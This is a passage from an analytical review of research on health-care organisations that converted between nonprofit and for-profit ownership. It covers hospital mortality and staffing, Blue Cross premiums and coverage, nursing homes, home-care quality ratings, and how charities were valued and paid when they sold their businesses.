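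The researchers think new managers cut too much, saw the results and relented. They doubt that the upheaval of a takeover caused the deaths, because deaths did not rise after conversions away from for-profit ownership, and case studies of converted hospitals had found no major disruption.

A rise of 9 points is very large, a third of the average one-year death rate in the study, but it rests on few patients. Only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions came one to two years after a conversion to for-profit ownership, so the estimate means roughly 18 additional deaths. Allowing for chance, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. Fewer than 100 admissions fell in the same period after a conversion in the other direction, so that check is weak. The study is decent evidence that something went wrong in those two years, but it can't reliably show how much the death rate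 rose.

This finding has some independent support. Farsi (2004), in *Changes in Hospital Quality after Conversion in Ownership Status*, reports that Yu-Chu Shen's nationwide study of heart-attack patients also found more deaths after hospitals became for-profit. In a separate study of conversions between 1987 and 1998, *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions*, Shen (2003) found that hospitals that became for-profit cut staff more than those that converted to other forms.

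Farsi's own study covered California between 1990 and 1998, when 15 nonprofit hospitals became for-profit and 11 for-profit hospitals became nonprofit. It excluded public hospitals, so it bears more directly than most studies on what happens when a charity's business gets shareholders. Farsi looked at in-hospital deaths among patients aged 65 and over, using about 249,000 admissions for heart attacks and 482,000 for heart failure.

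Conversions in both directions seemed to do harm, but to different patients. After nonprofits became for-profit, deaths among heart-attack patients rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13 per cent, while deaths from heart failure did not change. After for-profits became nonprofit, deaths from heart failure rose by 1.8 points, from an average of about 6 per cent, while the change in heart-attack deaths was small enough to be chance. Results were similar for patients who came in through the emergency room, who usually have little time to choose a hospital. A change in which patients chose the hospital is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

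The heart-attack results also show that a decline in quality before a conversion can be mistaken for an effect of the conversion. Heart-attack death rates had already been rising by about 0.6 percentage points a year at the for-profit hospitals that later became nonprofit. When Farsi ignored trends before conversion, becoming nonprofit looked dangerous and becoming for-profit looked harmless. The heart-attack findings reversed once Farsi took the earlier rise into account. Farsi criticised earlier researchers for assuming that quality had been constant before conversion, which is unfair to Picone and colleagues, who had measured it.

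There were so few conversions that a handful of unusual hospitals could produce results like these, and the increase in heart-attack deaths is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Still, the heart-failure deaths are evidence against attributing all the harm to the profit motive. They suggest that a change of ownership can itself harm patients, the explanation that Picone and colleagues had rejected.

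### Complications, free care and billing

Sloan's own data covered many more patients but followed them only until they left the hospital. The data included about 419,000 stays by older patients with one of five conditions, including stroke and hip fracture, at 1,215 hospitals, 49 of which converted from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership. After adjusting for the kinds of hospitals that converted, he found no effect on deaths in hospital. But among patients admitted for something other than pneumonia, the share who developed it as a complication rose from 3.8 to 5.0 per cent at converted hospitals, while it stayed at 4.2 per cent at the comparison hospitals. Adjustment reduced the rise to roughly half a percentage point. The rate did not rise at hospitals that converted away from for-profit ownership.

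If a hospital sends patients elsewhere sooner, fewer may die there even if no more survive. At the converted hospitals, the average stay fell from 8.5 to 7.0 days, a somewhat larger drop than at other hospitals, and patients became about 4 percentage points more likely to go to another hospital. Sloan thought shorter stays might explain why he found no change in deaths in the hospital even though deaths within a year had risen.

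Findings on access to care depend on whether researchers count patients or money. Sloan counted admissions and found that hospitals did not turn away uninsured patients, or those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, after becoming for-profit. Buyers had tended to choose hospitals that already had relatively few of these patients. Kenneth Thorpe and colleagues, whose work Sloan summarises, measured spending on free care and unpaid bills. It fell from 5.3 to 4.7 per cent of revenue when nonprofits became for-profit, a drop of about $400,000 per hospital. When public hospitals became for-profit, it fell from 5.2 to 2.7 per cent, or about $800,000.

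Both findings could be right. Sloan had no data on outpatients, so if a hospital admitted as many uninsured people as before but gave less free care in its clinics, he would have missed the reduction.

Billing changed more clearly than care did, at least for one group of illnesses. Medicare pays a fixed price for each diagnosis, so a hospital earns more if it records a more serious one. Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner found that, for pneumonia and other respiratory infections, the share of cases billed in the most expensive category rose between 1989 and 1996 by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at nonprofits that became for-profit. Sloan looked for the same pattern in the conditions he studied and did not find it. Some of the recoding may also have made the records more accurate. In the late 1990s Medicare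 started to check bills more aggressively, and some hospitals had to make large repayments.

### Conversions after 2000

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a more reassuring study in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2014. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. They looked at the two years before and after each conversion, excluding the conversion year.

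According to *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others, which makes the effect of conversion about 1.8 points. Deaths and hospitals' scores for following recommended treatment did not meaningfully change. The proportions of poor, disabled and minority patients also stayed the same. In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called ownership status "a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care.

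This is good support for the regulation view, but the researchers used Medicare data, so they could not see what happened to younger people without insurance. They also had no reliable measure of charity care, which they acknowledged might have fallen. Nor could they tell where the extra profit came from. The hospitals might have become more efficient or charged private insurers more.

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about poorer patients. It compares 258 public hospitals that moved to private control between 2000 and 2018 with public hospitals that did not. None of the 258 had been a private nonprofit, and not all became for-profit, because private control could mean a nonprofit operator as well as a company. The study still shows what happens when an operator has to make a hospital pay for itself.

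The hospitals had been losing about 4 per cent of revenue. Under private control, revenue per patient rose by about 6 per cent, enough by itself to produce a small surplus. The hospitals also employed fewer people per patient. Part of the extra revenue came from treating fewer people on Medicaid, which tends to pay less than other insurers. The number of Medicaid patients fell by nearly 15 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for patients overall.

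Those patients might have gone to other hospitals nearby, so Duggan and colleagues also looked at whole local markets. Other hospitals seem to have absorbed the patients with insurance other than Medicaid. But Medicaid patients' hospital use fell by 4 per cent across the market, which the researchers interpret as a loss of access. It fell by 12 per cent in areas where a few hospitals dominated, and the researchers found no effect where there was more competition. They could not rule out that some of the missing stays had been unnecessary, and they left the quality of care to future studies.

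### Purchases by private-equity firms

Private-equity firms buy companies with money from investors and lenders, and the companies they buy have to repay the loans. Two studies published in September 2025 have conflicting findings on whether such purchases caused patient deaths.

Sneha Kannan and colleagues used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare 49 hospitals bought by private-equity firms with 293 similar hospitals. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* reports that the purchases led to seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency-department visits, on top of a previous rate of 52. Relative to the comparison hospitals, salary spending fell by 18 per cent in emergency departments and 16 per cent in intensive care. The acquired hospitals also transferred more patients and shortened intensive-care stays. The researchers think staff cuts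 probably caused the extra deaths, but they did not test this directly.

Financial distress is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the hospitals of the 1990s. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that private-equity firms tend to buy financially healthier hospitals, which can carry more debt.

*Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023; later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*) covers 281 deals between 2001 and 2018 in which private-equity firms or other for-profit buyers acquired 610 hospitals. At the hospitals that private-equity firms bought, death and readmission rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia did not rise, but patients were less satisfied. Total employment at these hospitals fell by 6 per cent. The number of nurses, pharmacists and physicians dropped over the first four years but recovered within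 eight, while the number of administrators was still 20 per cent lower at the end of that period.

Part of the disagreement may come from which deaths the researchers counted. Kannan and colleagues looked at every kind of emergency visit, and it takes a very large number of visits to detect a rise from 52 to 59 deaths per 10,000. Gao and colleagues looked at three diagnoses, and a thinly staffed emergency department could do harm that does not show up in those figures. The findings on staffing also conflict. Kannan and colleagues found deep cuts in the departments where nurses and doctors matter most, whereas Gao and colleagues concluded that private-equity firms mostly cut administration.

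It is unclear how much of this evidence concerns conversions. Miller does not report how many of the 49 hospitals had been nonprofits, and the summary that the Cato Institute published of Gao and colleagues' research does not give the number for theirs. A sale between for-profit owners is not a conversion, so the average results for all purchases are only indirect evidence. Gao and colleagues did separate the two groups when they studied staffing, and found that the number of administrators fell by 33 per cent in the long run at former nonprofits, much more than at hospitals that had already been for-profit. They suggest that nonprofits may have employed too many administrators because no investors were watching, or may have kept them because they cared more about patients' satisfaction.

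Poorer patients may also have been worse off. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, studied 66 hospitals that private-equity firms acquired between 2014 and 2018. These hospitals' share of local Medicaid births fell by 12 per cent relative to similar hospitals.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Hospitals | Years | Deaths and complications | Staff, finances and access |
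|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picone and colleagues | 133 government or nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit | 1984–1995 | Deaths within a year up 9 points in years 1–2, no difference from year 3 | Staff and wages down, margins up 6 points |
| Sloan | 49 government or nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit | 1988–1996 | Deaths in hospital unchanged, pneumonia complications up | No fall in uninsured or Medicaid admissions |
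| Farsi | 15 Californian nonprofits that became for-profit, 11 for-profits that became nonprofit | 1990–1998 | Heart-attack deaths up after conversion to for-profit, heart-failure deaths up after conversion to nonprofit | Not studied |
| Joynt and colleagues | 237 hospitals that became for-profit | 2003–2010 | No meaningful change in deaths | Margins up 1.8 points more than elsewhere, same share of poor patients |
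| Duggan and colleagues | 258 public hospitals that moved to private control | 2000–2018 | Left to future studies | Fewer staff per patient, Medicaid patients down about 15% |
| Gao and colleagues | 610 hospitals that private-equity firms or other for-profit buyers acquired | 2001–2018 | No rise in deaths at private-equity hospitals | Administrators down 20% at private-equity hospitals, medical staff down and then back |
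| Kannan and colleagues | 49 hospitals that private-equity firms acquired | 2009–2019 | 7 more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits | Full-time staff down 11.6% |

Every study that measured staffing found cuts, at least for a few years, and hospitals' finances generally improved. The claim that private hospitals behave much alike whoever owns them is therefore too strong. Researchers still disagree about how often these changes harmed patients.

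Results on deaths may differ because the studies covered different periods. Joynt and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence of harm came from the 1990s, before national programmes such as Hospital Compare began to monitor hospitals' quality and before consumer groups had much influence. If monitoring made bad care easier to see, owners had less room to cut quality unnoticed. This explanation fits the theory well, but none of these studies tested it. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because emergency deaths at private-equity hospitals rose after those programmes had begun.

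Much of the harm appeared in outcomes few people would have checked, such as deaths months after discharge, complications, and free care outside the wards. Someone who checked only deaths in hospital would have missed most of it. However, Farsi also found more heart-attack deaths in hospital, which are a highly visible outcome.

Length of follow-up can't fully explain why the studies differ. An average over many years can hide early harm: in Picone and colleagues' preferred results the harm was gone by the third year, and in Gao and colleagues' study the medical staff eventually returned. But Joynt and colleagues examined the same two years after conversion in which Picone and colleagues had found extra deaths, so something else must explain the difference between those two studies. It may well be chance, since the larger estimate is based on only about 200 admissions.

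Results also differed by type of buyer. In Gao and colleagues' data, for-profit buyers other than private-equity firms cut medical staff but not administration. Their hospitals had a 16 per cent chance of closing within eight years, compared with 2 per cent for private-equity hospitals, according to the Cato Institute. The gap may partly reflect which hospitals each kind of buyer chose.

Some takeovers improved care. McClellan and Staiger describe a hospital with a poor record that got better after a for-profit company bought it. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Eren Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) covers 125 German hospitals that changed hands between 2012 and 2016, including all types of buyer and seller. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to other hospitals. The acquired hospitals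 became more likely to have a laboratory for treating blocked arteries, and they employed more nurses for about two years. Eren Bayindir and colleagues think Germany's fixed prices helped, because a buyer cannot profit by charging more. But Medicare also paid American hospitals a fixed price per stay, and Picone and colleagues still found more deaths among Medicare patients. In the first years after a takeover, the German buyers spent money on equipment and nurses, while the American buyers of the 1980s and 1990s cut staff.

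## What happened at health insurers, nursing homes and home-care agencies

A health insurer that converts can raise premiums, pay doctors and hospitals less, or avoid customers who are likely to fall ill. Opponents of the Blue Cross conversions feared all three. Insurers avoid these customers through underwriting, which means estimating how much an applicant will cost and then setting a price or refusing to sell. Insurers don't treat patients, so they can't neglect them as a hospital can. Nursing homes and home-care agencies are more like hospitals, but researchers have learned less from their conversions.

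### Early evidence on Blue Cross insurers

More pressure for profit does not have to hurt customers. Beaulieu describes three ways a converted insurer could earn more. It could stop using money from some customers to subsidise others, which only moves money to shareholders. It could invest in new products. Or it could run more efficiently because its managers now have a clear goal and owners who hold them to it. The second and third could leave customers better off.

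Hall and Conover (2003) also concluded that pressure for profit could lead to good or bad changes. Gray (2003), who edited the journal that published their assessment, described it as the most thorough at the time. They interviewed people who knew the insurers well, analysed data, reviewed earlier research, and read the evidence states had gathered when deciding on conversions. In related work for North Carolina, they looked at what had happened in California, Georgia, Missouri and Virginia, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*.

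Hall and Conover found little evidence that converted insurers had raised premiums faster than medical costs were rising, or had become much stricter about whom they covered. The most visible change was that the insurers pushed doctors and hospitals harder for discounts, which is bad for hospitals but may help keep premiums down. At the state level, they saw no serious harm to the affordability of health care or access to it. They also warned that a lack of definitive proof of harm did not mean conversions were neutral, and that the next state might fare differently.

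### Premiums where the insurer was large

Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied Blue Cross conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets, using data from employers' health plans between 1997 and 2009. Dafny compared premium changes in these markets with those in markets that had no conversion, then separated the markets by the Blue Cross insurer's market share before the conversion.

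Premiums hardly changed on average, but they rose where the converting insurer had been large, and its rivals raised theirs too. The table shows estimates from the online appendix to Dafny's article, for a sample of 47 states, as percentages of the average premium index. The estimates cover plans in which the insurer, not the employer, bears the cost of claims.

| Change in premiums | Blue Cross insurer had a small share | Blue Cross insurer had a large share |
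|---|---|---|
| All insurers | −2% (could be chance) | +10% |
| The Blue Cross insurer | +3% (could be chance) | +15% |
| Its rivals | −3% (could be chance) | +10% |

A 2012 draft, which The Incidental Economist quotes, set the cutoff between small and large market shares at 20 per cent and estimated the rise in high-share markets at about 13 per cent.

A small insurer loses customers if it charges more than its competitors. A large insurer can raise prices more easily, and its rivals can then raise theirs without losing customers to it. Dafny concluded that nonprofit insurers large enough to raise prices this way are less likely to do so.

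Better service could explain the higher premiums only if the rivals had improved by about as much as the converted insurer. Dafny also estimated quality from which plans employees chose when offered several, and found no sign that it rose after conversions. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

Dafny still found an increase in premiums after leaving out any one of the 11 states. The increase grew from about 2 per cent in the year of conversion to 12 per cent from the third year on. The extra deaths that Picone and colleagues found at converted hospitals had faded by the third year. However, there was no clear increase for employers that paid their workers' claims themselves and hired an insurer only to run the plan.

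Some of the insurers were mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, when they became for-profit. In Dafny's appendix, premiums rose by about 6 per cent when mutuals became for-profit, but not when nonprofits became for-profit directly or became mutuals. Only a few insurers took each route, so these differences may not mean much. Still, the study is better evidence about large insurers that acquire shareholders than about charities.

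Dafny's findings conflict less with Hall and Conover's than they seem to. Like Hall and Conover, Dafny found little change on average. Hall and Conover relied on statewide measures, which can hide increases in individual markets, and they wrote too early to see much of what Dafny saw. The conversions Dafny studied took place between 2001 and 2003, according to *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?* (Lieber, 2017), and the largest increases came several years later. Of the four states Hall and Conover examined for North Carolina, only Missouri is among Dafny's 11.

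Lieber also cites a 2004 study by Town and colleagues, who found no change in premiums, profits or patients' use of care when HMOs switched from nonprofit to for-profit. That would fit Dafny's results if few of those HMOs dominated their markets.

### Who had insurance afterwards

Lieber found that health insurance coverage rose after the conversions, although opponents had also feared it would fall. He used about two million survey responses from adults aged 22 to 64, covering 1987 to 2008, to compare the 16 states where a Blue Cross insurer converted with the rest. Five years after a conversion, the share of people with insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than the earlier trend implied, which amounts to roughly a million more insured people.

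Coverage in the converting states had been falling relative to other states for years, and Lieber counts the end of that decline as a gain. If the decline would have stopped anyway, his method overstates the benefit of conversions. To check for this, he looked at places where an insurer had tried to convert and failed, often because of disputes over assets or executives' bonuses. Coverage did not recover there, which makes it less likely that insurers had chosen to convert where a recovery was already coming.

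But the gains went only to healthy people without disabilities, and only in states without community rating, the legal requirement that insurers charge everyone the same rate regardless of health. Lieber takes both patterns as signs that the insurers had become more selective about risk, so the sickest people may have been worse off even though more people had insurance.

Dafny found a similar sign in insurers' spending. After Blue Cross insurers converted, the share of premium income that their rivals spent on medical care rose by about 3.4 percentage points, while the Blue Cross insurers' own share barely changed. This would be expected if costly customers had moved to the rivals. *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, published by PNHP, a group that campaigns for public insurance, reproduces Dafny's conclusion that for-profit insurers are more likely to avoid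 people in poor health. Insurers could legally do so at the time.

Lieber found that more people had private insurance after a conversion, but Dafny found that the share of people on Medicaid rose by about 1.2 percentage points, and thought that some of them had previously been privately insured. Lieber's method picks up gradual changes that Dafny's could miss, which may explain part of the difference.

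Lieber's results on community rating support the regulation view. In 1993, for example, New York required every insurer selling to individuals and small groups to accept all applicants and charge them the same rate. Blue Cross insurers had once done this voluntarily as part of their mission. Lieber found no sign that a conversion changed who had insurance where the law required every insurer to do this.

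### How commercial the insurers already were

The Blue Cross insurers were supposed to be insurers of last resort, covering people nobody else would cover at a reasonable price. If they had stopped doing this before they converted, a study of conversions would find little harm because they had little of their mission left to lose.

William Jews was the chief executive of CareFirst, which ran the Blue Cross insurers in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. In 2002 testimony to Maryland's insurance regulator that Beaulieu quotes, Jews said that the role of insurer of last resort had shrunk once the government created Medicare and Medicaid in the 1960s, and that competition had forced most Blue Cross insurers to abandon community rating. CareFirst was asking for permission to convert at the time, so Jews had a reason to play down what the public would lose.

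Governments sometimes reached the same conclusion. Blue Cross insurers lost their federal tax exemption in 1987, though many kept exemptions from state taxes. In 2014 California revoked the state exemption of Blue Shield of California, which had remained a nonprofit, because it had failed to offer affordable coverage or other public benefits. This case counts against the control view, since the insurer fell short even though it had no shareholders.

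Beaulieu argues that regulators should therefore ask whether an insurer is fulfilling its mission before they ask what a conversion would change. If the insurer is not, the public gives up tax revenue, and other uses for the insurer's assets, to preserve a nonprofit that behaves like a for-profit company. Regulators could then allow the conversion, or they could reform the insurer's governance and hold it to its original purpose, if it could survive on those terms.

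Some insurers may also have become more commercial because they were planning to convert. Blue Cross of California's conversion lasted from January 1993 to May 1996, and Lieber, citing Hall and Conover, says insurers changed their practices before the legal process ended. Consumer Reports, which campaigned on these conversions, has a study on its website (2013) of Premera, an insurer in Washington and Alaska. The study reported that underwriting became more aggressive and medical spending fell after some conversions elsewhere. In some cases spending had started to fall just before the conversion, as companies prepared for it.

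Hall and Conover treated conversion as a process because its effects can begin before the legal date. A researcher who measures from the legal date will count those early effects in the "before" period and so underestimate the change. Lieber tested whether results differed where the process had taken longer and found no clear difference.

Before conversion, the insurers' mission had probably weakened but not disappeared. If they became choosier about whom they covered after converting, as Lieber's and Dafny's results suggest, they must previously have covered some people whom a commercial insurer would have avoided.

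### Nursing homes

Nursing homes are a standard example of a service that buyers cannot judge, so they should be a good place to look for harm from conversions. Some homes have converted from nonprofit to for-profit, and others from for-profit to nonprofit. In a 2008 study, David Grabowski and David Stevenson used data on both kinds of conversion from 1993 to 2004 to examine how ownership affects homes' performance.

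*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reviews American and Swedish studies in which homes that became for-profit later got worse on some measures of quality. Homes that went from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved, but they were already improving before the conversion, so it is hard to credit the new owners. Homes that became for-profit may also have differed from others in ways that researchers could not measure.

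Nursing homes that are sold can differ from other homes even before the sale. *Ownership Change and Care Quality* compares 80 Minnesota homes that changed owners between 2014 and 2019 with 262 that did not. In 2013, the first group already had fewer nursing hours per resident, kept fewer of their staff and had lower scores for residents' quality of life. But 68 per cent of the homes that changed owners were already for-profit, compared with 16 per cent of the others, so the gap may partly reflect differences between for-profit and nonprofit homes.

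Only 21 per cent of the Minnesota sales turned a home into a for-profit. Nationally, the share was even smaller. *Skilled Nursing Facility Changes in Ownership and Short-Stay Medicare Patient Outcomes* counts 1,459 homes that changed ownership between 2016 and 2019, and only 93 of them went from nonprofit to for-profit. Average results for nursing-home sales therefore mostly reflect one company selling to another.

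### Home-care agencies

Home-care agencies send nurses, therapists and aides to patients' homes, where usually no manager or inspector is watching. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified 429 agencies that changed owners between 2016 and 2019. Of these, 289 were for-profit both before and after the change, and 60 went from nonprofit or public to for-profit. The study compared the 57 of those 60 that had enough data with similar nonprofit agencies that had not changed owners.

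The headline results cover all the sales the researchers analysed, so they mainly describe for-profit agencies. In that group, the number of registered nurses fell by about 17 per cent and home health aides by 26 per cent. The estimates for the 57 converted agencies were similar, at 15 and 22 per cent, but with so few agencies, chance could explain both. The time aides spent on each visit did fall at the converted agencies, by about 14 per cent. That estimate is also uncertain, because visit times at these agencies were already following a different trend from those at other agencies before the sale.

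Medicare gives home-care agencies a quality rating of up to five stars. The average rating at the 57 converted agencies started at about 3.35 stars and rose by 0.39 stars relative to the comparison agencies. There was no clear increase at agencies that had been for-profit all along.

Patients did not obviously benefit. The rating relies heavily on agencies' own reports about their patients, such as whether someone can bathe or walk more easily. Medicare's payment records, which are harder to embellish, showed no change in how many patients were hospitalized or visited an emergency department within 60 days. Zhang and colleagues suspect that new owners learned to report better results because a higher rating attracts patients. This resembles the change in billing at converted hospitals.

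The details only partly support that suspicion. Over the three years after conversion, the reported improvements in walking, bathing and managing medicines hardly changed at the 57 agencies, although an agency could inflate these measures most easily. Only one self-reported measure clearly rose. Care started on time more often, by 1.9 percentage points, but the trend in this measure had also been different before the sale. Some of the higher rating may therefore reflect better organisation.

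About one in six episodes of home care led to a hospital admission, and the data make it unlikely that the change of ownership raised this share by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the new owners cut corners, this did not put many more patients in hospital within two months.

### Market power and weak measurement

Customers could see premiums rise, but in markets with a dominant insurer they had few good alternatives. Duggan and colleagues' findings on public hospitals fit this pattern, since Medicaid patients lost access mainly where a few hospitals dominated. Owners cutting quality that nobody can measure does not explain the rise in premiums, because premiums are easy to observe.

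A regulator can also check market power before allowing a conversion. CareFirst argued that competition would stop it from raising premiums. Beaulieu found that CareFirst's two insurers in Washington, D.C., had 51 per cent of the market by enrolment in 2001, and that one of them had 72 per cent of the policies sold to individuals. Those shares are far above the 20 per cent at which premiums rose in Dafny's draft.

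It is harder to test whether weak measurement leads to harm, because researchers often depend on the same records as regulators. Researchers could detect insurers' apparent preference for healthier customers only by comparing many states over many years, which no applicant or local official could have done at the time. They have even less evidence about home care, where payment records show whether a patient went to hospital but not whether an aide with less time per visit rushed the patient's bath.

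## Whether charities were paid what their assets were worth

A charity that sells its business can pursue its mission with the proceeds only if the buyer pays what the business is worth. In the 1980s, buyers of health plans often paid a small fraction of that. Some states later recovered large sums from their Blue Cross insurers, usually after someone outside the deal challenged the first offer, while other states got almost nothing. OpenAI's restructuring made its nonprofit the richest charity in the United States, but the nonprofit may still have been underpaid.

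### How to value a nonprofit business

A nonprofit has no shares, so it has no market price. An appraiser can estimate its value from its expected earnings, its assets minus its debts, or the prices buyers have paid for similar businesses.

Sloan treats the second method as the test of a fair price. The appraiser forecasts the cash the business will produce each year and discounts it, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The discount rate is the cost of capital, the return investors could expect from other investments of similar risk. If a business will produce the same amount *E* every year and the cost of capital is *r*, it is worth *E/r*. A hospital that produces $10 million a year is worth $100 million at a cost of capital of 10 per cent. If its cash flow will grow by 3 per cent a year, it is worth $10 million/(0.10 − 0.03), or about $143 million. Small changes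 in the assumptions change the valuation a lot, which gives an advantage to whoever chooses them.

Adding up buildings and equipment is simpler but misses much of the value, especially at an insurer or an HMO, which is valuable mainly for its name, its contracts with doctors and hospitals, and its list of subscribers. According to an American Prospect article by a Consumers Union campaigner, some regulators counted only tangible property. Some valuations left out the trademark, although trademark experts thought Blue Cross might be the best-known name in the country after Coca-Cola. The article argued that appraisers should value the business on what it could earn for an owner and ignore what it had earned as a charity.

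Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. Suppose a company has 100 shares that trade at $10 each. Somebody who buys a few shares gets little more than a portion of the profits, but somebody who buys 51 can replace the managers, change the strategy or sell the company, and might pay $13 a share for that power. The extra $3 is the control premium. A charity that gives up control of a business for only the market price of its shares has given that premium away.

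### Why insiders prefer a low price

In an ordinary sale, sellers push for a high price because they keep the money. A charity's directors don't lose their own money if the price is too low, and some may gain. If the executives who run the charity will own 20 per cent of the new company, every dollar the company avoids paying the charity is worth about 20 cents to them. These executives also know more about the business than any regulator does, and they usually supply the figures used to value it.

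When HealthNet, a Californian HMO, converted in 1992, 33 of its executives bought 20 per cent of the company for $1.5 million. By April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million. The American Prospect lists four earlier conversions of health plans that followed a similar pattern:

| Health plan | Value at conversion | Later market value |
|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million (less than a year later) |
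| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20 million (1986) |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million (1985) | $40 million (1986) |
| Family Health Plan (FHP) | $38 million | $135 million (two years later) |

These examples come from a campaigner, and the later values may include growth and money from new shareholders. Those might explain much of FHP's increase, but they don't explain PacifiCare's well, because its value rose 125-fold in under a year.

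HealthNet's own conversion also shows how much challenging a valuation could increase the payment to charity. The company had nearly 900,000 members and said it was worth $104 million. Consumers Union objected, the state regulator rejected the figure, and several competitors made bids. HealthNet turned them all down, but it had to raise its offer to $300 million in cash plus 80 per cent of the new company's shares. By 1996 the resulting foundation had between $800 million and $900 million.

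The shares mattered as much as the cash. When an appraiser values a charity's assets too low, a charity that sells for cash loses the difference to the buyer, but one that takes shares recovers part of it when the market corrects the price. The executives still did extremely well, because they had bought their 20 per cent at a price that valued all the shares at $7.5 million.

Regulators were often poorly equipped to resist, since most had little experience of such deals and few staff to examine them. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* points out that an insurance commissioner may also care more about keeping the new company solvent than about paying the charity, and so may prefer a smaller payment.

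### Blue Cross insurers in California, Georgia and Nevada

California law required nonprofit health insurers to give charity the value of any assets they moved into a for-profit business. Blue Cross of California tried to avoid this by calling its plan a restructuring. It would put about 90 per cent of its assets into a new company, WellPoint, and sell some of WellPoint's shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it was not converting because it would keep 80 per cent of the shares. The state approved the plan in December 1992 without requiring any payment to a foundation.

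A state legislator, Phil Isenberg, then got Blue Cross to promise charitable donations of at least $5 million a year for 20 years. That adds up to $100 million, which Governing and Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* both give as the company's first offer. If the $100 million was to come in these instalments, it was worth only about half that at the time, at a discount rate of 8 per cent.

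Gary Mendoza, who became the state's corporations commissioner in 1993, thought this inadequate, so he reopened the matter and hired independent consultants to value the company. In September 1994, Blue Cross proposed to give all of the nonprofit's assets to a foundation. The proposal was worth more than $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support*. When the conversion closed in 1996, two foundations received over $3.2 billion in cash and WellPoint shares.

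The nonprofit, Blue Cross, already owned most of WellPoint, and the dispute was mainly about whether those shares belonged to the public. Once Blue Cross conceded that they did, the stock market set much of the price, so Mendoza got 32 times as much without haggling over an appraisal. WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, said the charities had benefited from the company's good performance. That probably explains some of the increase after 1994, but the company had first offered the charities almost none of that benefit.

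Governing attributes much of Mendoza's success to WellPoint's political mistakes, which included insulting an important legislator and annoying the governor. WellPoint survived the payment, and its share price had tripled by the time the article appeared.

Before converting, Georgia's Blue Cross plan got a 1995 state law passed that made it easier to convert and to argue that it owed the public nothing. Regulators approved the conversion without assessing any charitable obligation. Nine consumer groups sued in 1997, and in 1998 the company agreed to transfer between $70 million and $80 million to a new foundation. The American Prospect had predicted that executives and investors would gain hundreds of millions of dollars. If that was right, the lawsuit recovered less than half of what the public had lost.

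Nevada's loss was probably due to timing. Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, when both were nonprofits, and Nevada's regulators did not value the Nevada plan before its assets left the state. When the Colorado plan later became for-profit, Nevada had no claim on the proceeds. It received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

Colorado did much better from the same conversion, because it had already passed a law dedicating the plan's assets to a foundation. The insurer Anthem first offered $100 million. Other companies then showed interest, and Anthem raised its offer to $155 million to match a rival bid. Jack Ehnes, the state's former insurance commissioner, thought bidding was a better guide to value than any hearing or theoretical audit. Even so, the price was almost certainly too low, because the Colorado plan had agreed to pay Anthem large fees for withdrawing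 from their deal, and these fees put off other buyers.

Several states recovered money later, after missing their first chance. Anthem paid $45 million in Kentucky and $28 million in Ohio to settle claims over mergers that regulators had approved years earlier. Missouri's foundation received shares that were later worth about $400 million. Most of these sums came from settlements, so they reflect each side's chances in court as well as the value of the assets. Virginia accepted $175 million from its Blue Cross plan without an independent assessment, according to The American Prospect.

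### What hospital buyers earned

Research on hospital prices starts with the buyer's return. If a buyer pays a fair price, its return should be close to the cost of capital. A buyer that pays $80 million for a hospital that produces $10 million a year earns 12.5 per cent. If the cost of capital is 10 per cent, the hospital was worth $100 million and the seller got $20 million too little.

Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan made such calculations for a sample of hospital purchases going back to the early 1980s. Sloan reports that returns varied widely but on average were well above the cost of capital when a hospital became for-profit, and somewhat closer to it after other changes of ownership. This suggests that many charities and governments sold to for-profit buyers too cheaply.

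An earlier study by Sloan and colleagues found returns closer to the cost of capital. It deserves less weight than the later study because it covered only North and South Carolina and followed the hospitals for a shorter time, so its measured returns depended more on forecasts and less on what buyers actually earned.

Neither study settles whether charities were paid what their assets were worth, and Sloan himself wrote that the literature had given no clear answer on price. Buyers often promised to keep unprofitable services going, which can justify a lower price. The researchers could adjust for these promises only crudely, and if they adjusted too little, they overstated how badly the sellers had done.

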